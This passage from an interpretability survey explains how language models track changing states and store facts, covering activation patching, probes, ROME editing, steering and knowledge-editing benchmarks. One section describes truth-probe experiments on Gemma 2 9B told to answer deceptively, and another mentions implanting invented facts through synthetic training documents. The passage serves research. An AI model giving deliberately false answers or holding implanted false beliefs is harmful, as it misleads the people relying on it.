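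Query-time tracking predicts this pattern, but the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates it. With seven boxes, at most about one mentioned object in seven is in the box named in the question, so a local probe that always output "no" would be right about 86% of the time.

In CodeLlama, the local probes at the final "the" identified 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of their predictions were correct (precision). At the box's number in the question, one or two words earlier, recall was only 36% and precision only 9%. Similar probes at the box numbers in the operations had 29% recall and 13% precision. The model therefore seems to collect most of this information only at the end.

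The result for the operations is weaker than it looks because Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer there. In a transformer, attention in each layer reads earlier tokens' inputs to that layer, so later tokens cannot read the last layer's output. If the model stored an updated state for later use, it would have to be in an earlier layer.

The models also did the task poorly in the format that the researchers probed. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a non-empty box 12.6% of the time after one relevant operation. Llama gave the exact contents of a box, empty or not, 28.8% of the time without worked examples and 91.3% of the time with two. The probes may therefore have missed a record that appears only when the model does the task well.

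Even if the model computes the box's state only after the question appears, it could still work through the operations one at a time as the final token passes through the layers. Probes for earlier states of the box should then do best in earlier layers. Instead, earlier and final states became decodable at about the same depth, although this analysis used only cases that the models had answered correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models process the operations in parallel.

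### Putting an object into a box

The sentence "Put the plum in Box 1" adds a binding without altering the others. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama retrieves the plum with much the same kind of circuit as it uses for an object from the original description. The two circuits share many of the heads that copy the answer at the end and many of those that determine where the copying heads attend. Different heads collect the information from the original clause and from the put sentence, but they have similar functions. Retrieval still worked fairly well when the researchers swapped these two groups between the circuits.

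The two circuits also send the object's position through the same part of the activation space. The researchers looked for a small subspace that, when patched, would redirect the model to a different object in the description. Patching it redirected the model's retrieval of added objects equally well. The model therefore seems to treat an added object as another labelled clause to search.

This search often gives incomplete answers. CodeLlama named a correct object first 91% of the time but gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named either the original contents or the added object, but not both. If the model had kept an updated record such as "Box 1: apple, plum", naming both should have been easier.

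### The remove tag

Removal is harder to study because its effect is the absence of an object from the model's answer. When the text included a remove sentence, CodeLlama gave higher scores to most of the objects mentioned, but the removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. The effect was smaller but still present when the question was about a different box. It also appeared in two of three models whose pretraining, according to Tang and colleagues, did not include code.

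The researchers suspected that the model tags the object as removed. They trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed, using the activations at the object and the box number ("pear" and "2" in "Remove the pear from Box 2"). The probes were highly accurate at both tokens, and more accurate at the box number.

They then erased the information that each set of probes used, by projecting it out one layer at a time. For each operation, they used 100 texts that the model had answered correctly. Erasing the information at "pear" in the early layers made the model name the pear again, but erasing it at "2" did not, even in many layers at once. Neither did pushing the activation towards "present".

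Here again, the model does not use the more decodable site, but the box number's advantage in decoding depends on move sentences. In "Move the pear from Box 2 to Box 1", both box numbers come after "pear", so a probe at "pear" cannot identify which box loses it. When Tang and colleagues left out move sentences, the object probe was almost perfect and the box probe did clearly worse. The difference in causal effects between the two sites is therefore more convincing than the difference in decodability.

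The position of the tag explains why removing an object from one box also affects the model's answers about other boxes. The model reads "Remove the pear" before "from Box 2", so a tag written at "pear" can record only that a pear was removed. Such a tag would make the model less likely to answer "pear" when asked about any box. The original test could not detect this because each kind of object appeared in only one box.

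For additions, erasing the "present" tag at the box number did work in a few early layers, where it made the model leave out the added object but still name the others. Sentences about moving an object behaved like a removal combined with an addition.

### Three mistakes that the tag predicts

The tag suggests that models should fail when an object is removed from one box but ought to remain in another. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations:

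- An impossible removal: the pear is in Box 2, and the text says to remove the pear from Box 1. Box 2 should still hold the pear.
- A duplicate: there is a pear in each box, and the text removes the one in Box 1. Box 2 should still hold the other.
- A return: the text removes the pear from Box 2 and then puts it in Box 1. Box 1 should now hold the pear.

An answer counted as a failure if it left out the object as though it had disappeared from every box. For the failures, the researchers erased the tag at the object in the remove sentence and checked whether the model now named the object. They tried one layer at a time and reported the best result:

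| Situation | Failures, 13B | Repaired, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Duplicate | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

These predictions came from the mechanism rather than from known errors, so they are strong evidence that the tag affects ordinary answers. The repairs connect the mistakes to the tag more directly, but reporting only the best layer makes the repair rates look higher than they would for a layer chosen in advance.

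The three situations are not equally good tests. A careful human reader might also take "Remove the pear from Box 1" as a slip and assume that the pear in Box 2 has gone. The duplicate case is a clearer test because the sentence is accurate and only one pear leaves.

The return depends on the order of events, and removing a tag gives the model no information about which event came last. Tang and colleagues say this probably explains the 13B model's low repair rate. The 70B model rarely made this mistake, and its repair rate of 50% is based on only about three failures. It also kept the second pear in nearly three quarters of the duplicate texts, so it must have some information about which box an object left, or some other way to overcome the tag.

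### Why patching works poorly for removals

Patching works best as a test when the patched information makes the model name a particular object, as when a patched pointer made a model answer "beer" in the stories about drinks. If the patch instead carries the information that an object was removed, the model should stop naming that object, but many kinds of damage to the model would have the same effect.

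A suitable second text is also difficult to write. When researchers trace an object in a description, they can replace "apple" with "pear" and the text still makes sense. But if they make the same change in "Remove the apple from Box 1", the new instruction may be to remove a pear from a box that never held one. The result then partly reflects how the model responds to an impossible instruction.

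Tang and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a pair of texts in which transferring a removal by position should make the model name a specific remaining object. Patching the entire remove sentence worked best, with a success rate of about 15%. They concluded that position is not the main signal for removals. They have not identified the heads that connect the tag to the answer.

### Swapping two boxes

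Swaps are easier to patch than removals because every box still holds a specific object to name. Tracking a swap also requires more than finding the last sentence that mentions an object. Suppose Box 1 holds an apple, Box 2 a pear and Box 3 a plum, and the text says to swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. The right answer for Box 1 is now "pear", but the swap sentence names no fruit.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied such texts in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their proposal builds on binding identifiers, the tags that link a box to its object. Instead of giving every object a new tag after the swap, the model would change which tag it looks for when the question arrives. For a swap of boxes i and j, the change is

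ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

A question about Box 1 would start with tag 1. The swap changes that tag to 2, and the model retrieves the pear from the clause that first mentioned it.

Researchers traced information through Gemma 2 9B by patching activations between texts that differed in one box or object. In the later layers, information about the fruit moved from its original mention to the end of the prompt. Information about the boxes mattered mainly from the swap sentence onwards. This fits the proposal, but it also fits a model that updates its pointers as soon as it reads the swap, because that model would also retrieve the fruit from its original clause.

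Oh and Demberg compared patches at two sites, the full stop after the swap sentence and the colon after "Answer", and asked about each of the three boxes. If the full stop held a complete updated state, a patch there should change all three answers to match the other text. It affected only the box that the original question referred to. The patch at the colon had a stronger effect, which was consistent across all three questions.

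The stronger effect at the colon does not favour either strategy, because the colon comes after the question and even a model with a complete updated state would have to bring the answer there before writing it. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative. It is evidence against a complete record at that token, though some information about the swap was already there before the question. The model may still have spread an updated record over several words of the swap sentence.

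The researchers found that a small group of attention heads was enough for most of each model's accuracy. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 heads reached 89% accuracy when the others contributed only their average output. The full model reached 100%, and random groups of 38 heads reached 34%, about the same as guessing among three fruits. The groups found in the other three models reached 71% to 91%.

One subgroup of heads indicates where the answer is in the text, but not which fruit it is. The researchers took these heads' attention pattern from a second text, whose answer was in a different clause, and applied it to the original text. This raised the logit of the fruit in that clause by 6.79. When the second text contained different fruits but had its answer in the same clause as the original, the new fruit's logit rose by only 0.26.

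Another experiment tested whether the heads select by matching tags. A head compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens, and attends where they match. Changing the tag in the query shifted the logit difference between the two fruits by 4.25 towards the wrong one, compared with 0.48 for a random change. Changing the tags in the keys had a similar effect. Changing both returned attention almost to normal, as expected if the heads match tags, though a shift of 1.57 logits remained.

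The evidence for this account is weaker in the other models. In Gemma 3 12B, the query edit moved the balance by only 0.41. In the Llama models, the same edit moved it no more than a random change did, and changing both sides did not cancel the effect. All four models appear to have a compact circuit for swaps, but the evidence that it works by matching tags is good only in Gemma 2 9B.

### One change after another

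Gathering statements at the end becomes harder when each change depends on the one before. Suppose the text next swaps Boxes 2 and 3 and asks about Box 3. The model has to trace the contents of Box 3 back to Box 2 before the second swap, and then to Box 1 before the first, to get the answer "apple". It can't tell which part of the first swap matters until it has traced the second. Oh and Demberg tested texts with an additional distractor swap but left multiple swaps to future work.

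Transformers can learn to follow chains of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models trained or fine-tuned to track a set of items through a series of rearrangements, or permutations. Some learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in parallel over successive layers. Eight swaps could become four combined rearrangements, then two, then one, so the number of layers could grow more slowly than the number of swaps. Others first worked out whether the overall rearrangement amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, and then computed the rest. The paper leaves open whether models use either method for situations described in natural language.

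Tang and colleagues suspect their texts do not encourage either method, because each operation names the object it affects. A model can often find the answer by looking for the relevant names and ignoring the intermediate states. Tang and colleagues also note that writing out reasoning helps, which makes sense if the model can state the new contents after each step and search that text later.

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, asked whether a model has a reusable operation for each kind of change. He gave Qwen3-4B texts describing containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and actions that emptied or filled them. A probe on the layer 28 activation at the prompt's final token recovered the queried container's state with 83% accuracy. Replacing that activation with one for another state shifted the answer by about 2.3 logits more than a comparison patch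 did. The difference was about 4.4 logits at layer 36 and practically zero at layers 4 and 16.

He then fitted a formula for each action that predicts the activation after the action from the one before:

h_after ≈ W·h_before + b

An error of 1 means the formula does no better than assuming no change. At layer 28, the error on new containers was 0.52. Applying two formulas in turn gave an error of 0.81, worse than using the last one alone (0.69). A formula fitted directly to pairs of actions did better (0.44), so the main problem was combining the separate actions.

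This is consistent with a model that does not update its state by applying one operation after another. But in these texts, each action overwrites the previous contents, so the model does not need to combine actions. If the text says to fill a beaker with red and then with blue, the model only needs to find the last instruction. Swaps would be a fairer test of whether the model can combine actions.

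### Beakers and boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas found a state that changed with the text, whereas the studies of boxes found mostly separate statements that the model combines at the end. The models' architectures explain part of the difference. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other token, so the activations for "the second beaker has 2 green" can change when a later sentence drains that beaker. In CodeLlama, Gemma and Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations for "the pear is in Box 2" are the same whatever happens to the pear afterwards. Any updated state would have to be represented at a later token.

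The tasks also differ. BART and T5 had to write an instruction that was possible, so the contents of every beaker could matter. In the box task, a model can work out the contents of only the box named in the question, and only after the question names it.

In these results, no single token holds the whole state. Li, Nye and Andreas could recover a beaker's contents from its own description, but predictions from tokens in other beakers' descriptions were barely more accurate than guessing the most common contents. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so its final activations don't show that it updated the beakers one sentence at a time. The 2021 experiment shows that a fine-tuned encoder can prepare an edited state for its decoder to use, but not that a model reading from left to right does the same.

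The failure of the global probes does not prove that such a model stores no updated state. Linear probes for Othello boards also failed until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", and a similar change of labels might reveal the contents of the boxes. The updated state could also be spread across the tokens of the operations, with each part in a different layer. Yang notes that his study did not test other tokens, combinations of layers or the attention pathways.

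A stronger test would patch every token of the operations, in all layers, before the model reads the question, using activations from a second text with the same operations but different initial contents. A model that had stored the updated contents should then give the second text's answers about every box, while a model that goes back to the initial description should keep giving the original answers. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Oh and Demberg report such a test.

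## Facts stored during training

The texts about boxes state which fruit is where, but the prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain its answer, so the model must have learned "Paris" in training. Training stores such facts in the weights, and they affect the output only when the network turns them into activations. A stored-fact representation is a pattern in the activations that varies with a fact of this kind. For example, the activations at "France" and "Italy" may differ in a way that leads the model to answer "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy.

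Papers about knowledge in language models study at least three things:

- The attribute of a subject, such as Paris as the capital of France.
- An intermediate step in an inference. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first represent Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.
- The judgement that a statement is true, such as accepting "Paris is the capital of France" and rejecting the same sentence about Lyon.

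### A fact or an answer word

When an edit makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", it may have changed the represented location or only raised the score of the word "Rome", as with the edits to cups and tables. If the location changed, the model's output should also place the tower near the Tiber and still name Gustave Eiffel's company as the builder. If only the score rose, the output would still place the tower near the Seine, and it might place the Louvre in Rome as well.

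An edit that only makes a word more likely can still correct every answer it was built to correct. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that never detected contradictions. Given "Alice is married to Bob", it accepted "Alice is married to Alice". They built a steering vector from the difference between activations for right and wrong answers. When they applied the vector only to the questions the model had failed, the model answered all of them correctly.

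They then applied the vector to questions the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time, such as whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now called many of these inferences contradictions too. Correctness had depended almost entirely on which label the model gave, so the vector mainly pushed the model towards one label. This experiment is about logic, but the same check works for facts. Researchers can try the edit on questions that have the same possible answers but whose right answer should not change.

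### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls an attribute. It has the usual clean, corrupted and patched runs, but all three use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the model less likely to predict "Seattle". The patched run, called the restored run, keeps the noise but restores one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The main experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

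Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. Restoring the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

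In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, so those layers seem to depend on later MLPs to retrieve the fact. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the subject's attributes, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

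Like other patches, the restored state carries everything the model has retrieved about the Space Needle up to that point, not just its city. Tracing therefore shows where information about the subject matters, but it does not isolate a representation of the city. The size of the peaks also depends on the kind of corruption used.

### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues next edited the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds its attributes. To make key k return a new value v, the simplest version of the update is

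W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), and the Colosseum's key is (0, 1). As values, (1, 0) stands for Paris and (0, 1) stands for Rome. An edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's value to (0, 1) leaves the Colosseum's value at (0, 1). But if the Louvre's key is (0.8, 0.6), the edit changes its value from (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to Paris, to (0, 1.4), which has the same direction as Rome. ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit such side effects.

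The researchers tested ROME by using it to insert false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician". It still wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

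In the Curie example, the edit does more than make the word "medicine" more likely everywhere, but this is only one example. ROME also optimises the new value to produce the new answer, so its success on that answer is unsurprising, as it was for the directions that DAS trains. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", although both sentences state the same fact.

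### The wrong layer also works

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits generalised best in roughly the layers where tracing effects were largest. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the match for each fact separately, using 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers that researchers don't usually edit, such as layers 16 to 20.

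In GPT-J, edits at a layer were generally no more successful for facts that tracing found there, although they should be if editing works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

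There was little variation to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The 94.7% is therefore probably due largely to failures at that one layer. But the mismatch also appeared when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and related subjects, used GPT-2 XL, and tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

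Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. If layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the score for "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that raises the score for "Rome" by 10 can make the model answer "Rome" without changing those layers. A successful edit therefore lets the experimenter control an answer, but it is not evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer. Tracing may still correctly identify where information about the subject flows. The tests used short prompts about simple relations, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

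### Running a relation backwards

ROME's new value comes from optimisation on the desired answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived their edits from the model's own way of reading an attribute. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximated everything the network does between the subject's activation s and the final activation o with a linear formula:

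o ≈ Ws + b

They did not train W as a probe. They computed how a small change in s changes o, and averaged the result over eight examples. Inverting the formula gives the change to s that should produce a different answer o′:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

As a simple example, let s = (2, 5) and o = 3s₁ + 1, so the output is 7. To get 13, the edit adds (13 − 7)/3 = 2 to the first entry, which gives (4, 5). The second entry, which might hold another attribute of the same person, doesn't change. In the real model, the researchers inverted only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly add noise.

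They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Editing with the inverse worked more often:

| Relation | Formula matches the model | Edit produces the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 84% | 94% |
| Sport a person plays | 78% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41% | 55% |
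| Average of all relations | 59% | 81% |

An edit can succeed more often than the formula because it only has to make the chosen answer the most likely one, which a rough estimate of the direction can do. The averages are also higher because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and number of directions that worked best for each relation. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method matched its answers for this relation more than 6% of the time, so the model must retrieve those names in some other way.

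Writing the answer directly into the subject's activation did not reproduce these results, but replacing the whole activation with that of another subject with the desired attribute worked about as well as the edit. This is good evidence that the edit changes the information about the subject that later layers use. It is weaker evidence that the edit changed a fact, because the score counted only the first token of one answer. After changing Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, the researchers could have asked the model where he was born, to check that the edit left other attributes alone. When Heinzerling and Inui shifted activations along directions for numeric attributes, other attributes often changed too.

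The formula can also recover facts that the model does not use in its answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then ask for the capital. The model almost always repeated the falsehood and ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

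### From China to Nigeria

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several attributes with the same edit in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped features that became active together in neighbouring layers, and found groups for ten countries and for three kinds of fact (capital, currency and language).

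To steer from China to Nigeria, they set China's features to zero and strengthened Nigeria's. They could also replace the kind of fact, or both at once. The table shows how often the model gave the expected answer, by the kind of fact that this answer states:

| What the edit replaced | Capital | Currency | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Kind of fact | 100% | 85% | 95% |
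| Both | 100% | 77% | 93% |

When asked about China's language, the edited model answered "English", Nigeria's official language, and its next most likely answers included Yoruba and Igbo. Pushing the model towards one answer word could not also produce the right capital and currency, so these results are clear evidence of transfer.

The edit changes which country the question is about, though, not a fact about China. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, so replacing one may be much like replacing the word "China" in the prompt. An edit that changed the model's answer about China's capital but not its currency would be closer to changing a fact.

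Removing the country groups had few side effects. The model still answered questions about other countries perfectly, and accuracy on an unrelated translation task fell only to 93%. Deng and colleagues chose by hand which groups stood for which country or kind of fact. Steering with only the most influential feature worked less well, with average success rates of 83% for countries, 83% for kinds of fact and 75% for both.

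### What should follow from an edit

Changing one fact about the world usually changes others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question then test whether the model's other answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise. Existing editing methods changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of these questions.

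Later editing methods still miss many consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. It compares its own method with MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like edit over several layers, and with AlphaEdit, another recent editing method. The examples in the table are from Cohen and colleagues:

| What the question tests | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
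| Logical consequence: Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Edited fact as first step: the profession of Prince's sibling | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Edited fact as second step: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name: the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Old answers remain: Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 100% | 100% | 7% |
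| Other facts remain: Prince's mother is the same | 60% | 50% | 22% |

Edits made with AlphaEdit and SUIT always held when the question used another name for the subject, so they don't depend on one string of words. But the model's answers reflected the logical consequences of those edits only about a quarter of the time or less. MEMIT scored poorly even on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, so its low scores elsewhere may partly reflect general damage to the model.

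The two kinds of two-step question fail at very different rates. When the edited fact is the first step, the question names Prince, and the model can retrieve the new sibling as usual. When the edited fact is the second step, the question doesn't name Prince, and the model must first work out that he founded Paisley Park Records. It may then produce the key that triggers the edit only after the edited layers, or not at all. This would explain low scores, though scores of exactly zero for three different methods may also mean that there were few such questions.

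*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J separately on 240 questions where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second. It also tests each step alone, so a failed edit can be distinguished from a failure to combine two facts.

*RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that the problem gets worse as questions go from two steps to four. In *MQuAKE* (2023), most methods taught GPT-J recent real-world changes almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped sharply on questions that depended on those changes. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped a lot, as it does when models follow changes of state.

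Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, although the models still made many mistakes. The same models can infer more of the fact's consequences when it is in the prompt than after an edit, which suggests that the edit itself causes part of the problem.

Editing one sentence's worth of information may also be too narrow. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares AlphaEdit with training on synthetic articles, papers and textbooks that describe one invented fact in detail. Without precautions such as a special tag before each document, the trained model mentioned the invented fact in answers to unrelated questions.

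### From Dallas to Austin

Two-step questions let researchers edit something other than the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could represent Texas before reaching the answer, or it could have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

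To find candidates for the intermediate step, the researchers built a replacement model, which approximates the original model's MLPs with 30 million features. They used it to draw an attribution graph of how features influence one another on a given prompt. One path ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Another path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reach the answer both through Texas and directly.

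They then tested the first path in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. In the main test, they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

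Changing a direct answer is weaker evidence because an edit can make the model say "California" just by promoting that word. To answer "Sacramento" after experimenters insert California, the model has to apply a fact it learned in training, that Sacramento is California's capital. The result therefore shows that the model uses an intermediate representation and that later steps process the inserted state as they would have processed the original one.

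An alternative explanation is that some of the California features might promote the word "Sacramento" directly, since they came from a prompt with that answer. Lindsey and colleagues put the features that promote "Sacramento" in a separate group before measuring the effects, but they did the grouping by hand. Asking for the state's largest city would be a useful check, because the same swap should then change "Houston" to "Los Angeles" if the features represent California.

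Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also acknowledge that the replacement model is incomplete. It takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended where it did. The diagrams also simplify the graphs considerably. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, mainly when the inserted place was not a US state. The Dallas case shows that a production model can reason through an intermediate fact, but not how often it does so.

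### What moves a model from "True" to "False"

Many truth probes decode a model's judgement of a whole statement, not an attribute of one subject. *Decodability is Not Causality* applies one such probe to the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which labelled factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. Many of the features that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's behaviour.

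The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in each ranking had 12 features in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

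They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 13% |
| 54 features high in both rankings | 27% |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of broken output. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output much more than the shared features did, but they flipped fewer answers.

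The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random ones 1.0%. The probe's direction also affects behaviour, since removing it entirely flipped 18.1% of answers.

Part of the problem is that the first ranking ignores how active each feature is. A feature contributes to the probe's reading in proportion to its activation multiplied by its match with the probe's direction. A feature with a match of 0.9 that is never active contributes nothing, while one with a match of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. When the researchers took activation into account, the 16 features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the whole direction.

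It is less clear that these features represent truth. The model answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" (12%) and changed 4 of the "False" answers to "True" (4%). The paper presents the consistent direction of these changes as a sign that the features have a causal role, but most changes would be expected to go in that direction because most of the original answers were "True".

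Even that remaining difference would appear if the features only promoted the word "True". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit did not make the answers more truthful. Reversing the question would help show whether the features represent truth or only promote the word. If the model had to say "True" when a statement is wrong, removing features that represent truth should shift its answers towards "True", while removing features that promote the word should still shift them towards "False". The paper tested only one model and one layer in detail.

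## Why natural text is harder to test

Most of the experiments described so far use short prompts with one right answer, such as the fruit in a box or the capital of a country. Ordinary prose spreads its facts over many sentences and usually allows several next words. A short travel paragraph shows the trouble this causes:

"In July, Ana flew from London to Lisbon to see a friend. Her sister stayed at home in London."

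Suppose an experimenter edits the activations at "Lisbon" to move the city to another continent, to the spot in South America where Montevideo lies. No simulator gives the right answers after such an edit, as the rules of Othello do, so the experimenter has to work them out by hand:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| How long was Ana's flight? | Under 3 hours | About 13 hours |
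| What was the weather like? | Hot and dry | Cool, because July is winter there |
| What time is it in Lisbon at noon in London? | Noon | About 8 a.m. |
| Where is Ana's sister? | London | London |
| What is the capital of Spain? | Madrid | Madrid |
| Which currency did Ana need? | Euros | Pesos if Lisbon now belongs to Uruguay, euros if it still belongs to Portugal |
| Which language do people speak there? | Portuguese | Undefined |
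| Is Lisbon the capital of Portugal? | Yes | Undefined |

The city's new position determines the answers about the flight, the weather and the time, but doesn't affect those about the sister or the capital of Spain. The other answers depend on what else the edit changed. Moving a city to another continent would usually change its currency, but French Guiana is in South America and uses the euro because it is part of France. If the experimenter expects pesos and the model outputs "euros", the edit may have failed, or it may have moved the city but left it part of Portugal.

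If we learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of many possible worlds in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also lacks the source or conversation that would help a person interpret it. Even experts may disagree about less certain consequences. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change our estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. These examples concern edits to a model's stored knowledge, but editing its activations raises the same questions.

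### Jackets and sundresses

Even when the right answer is clear, the next word may not show it. If the paragraph continues "Ana had packed a", the model could write "suitcase", "book", "jacket" or "sundress". After the move to a southern winter, "jacket" should become more likely and "sundress" less likely. But if "jacket" rises from 2% to 4% while "suitcase" stays at 40%, the model still writes "suitcase", and an experiment that scores only the top word counts this as a failure.

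If none of these probabilities change, the experimenter can't tell whether the edit failed to move the city or the model doesn't use location to predict what people pack. Comparing groups of words, such as warm and light clothes, is more sensitive, but the experimenter has to choose the words.

Most words in a text don't depend on the city. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token correctly and with a clear margin. In documents that included news, meeting transcripts and book chapters, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. They counted only tokens that the model predicted confidently from the full text, which favours easy ones. When they required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay similar, the model needed more context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from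 Distant Text?* (2024) found that many tokens benefit from distant text, especially content words.

Ninety-six tokens can hold several sentences, including the name of the city, so these results don't show how often a model uses a location. They do suggest that the average loss over all tokens is a poor measure. If one token in fifty depends on where Lisbon is, and the edit raises the loss on that token by 1, the average rises by only 0.02.

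### Paris in Japan

A city's properties also tend to change together. *RAVEL* (2024) is a dataset of templates that ask for a city's country, continent, latitude, longitude, language and time zone. All six answers differ between Lisbon and Montevideo, so an edit built from the difference between the two cities can't show whether the model inferred a cold July from the latitude or just associates Uruguay with winter in July.

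Two benchmarks use the same templates to test whether an edit can separate such properties. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. *MIB* (2025) edits a city's country, continent or language. Half of its questions are about the edited property and half are about something else, so an edit that changes everything scores badly. *MIB* reports that methods can generally locate and separate the three properties.

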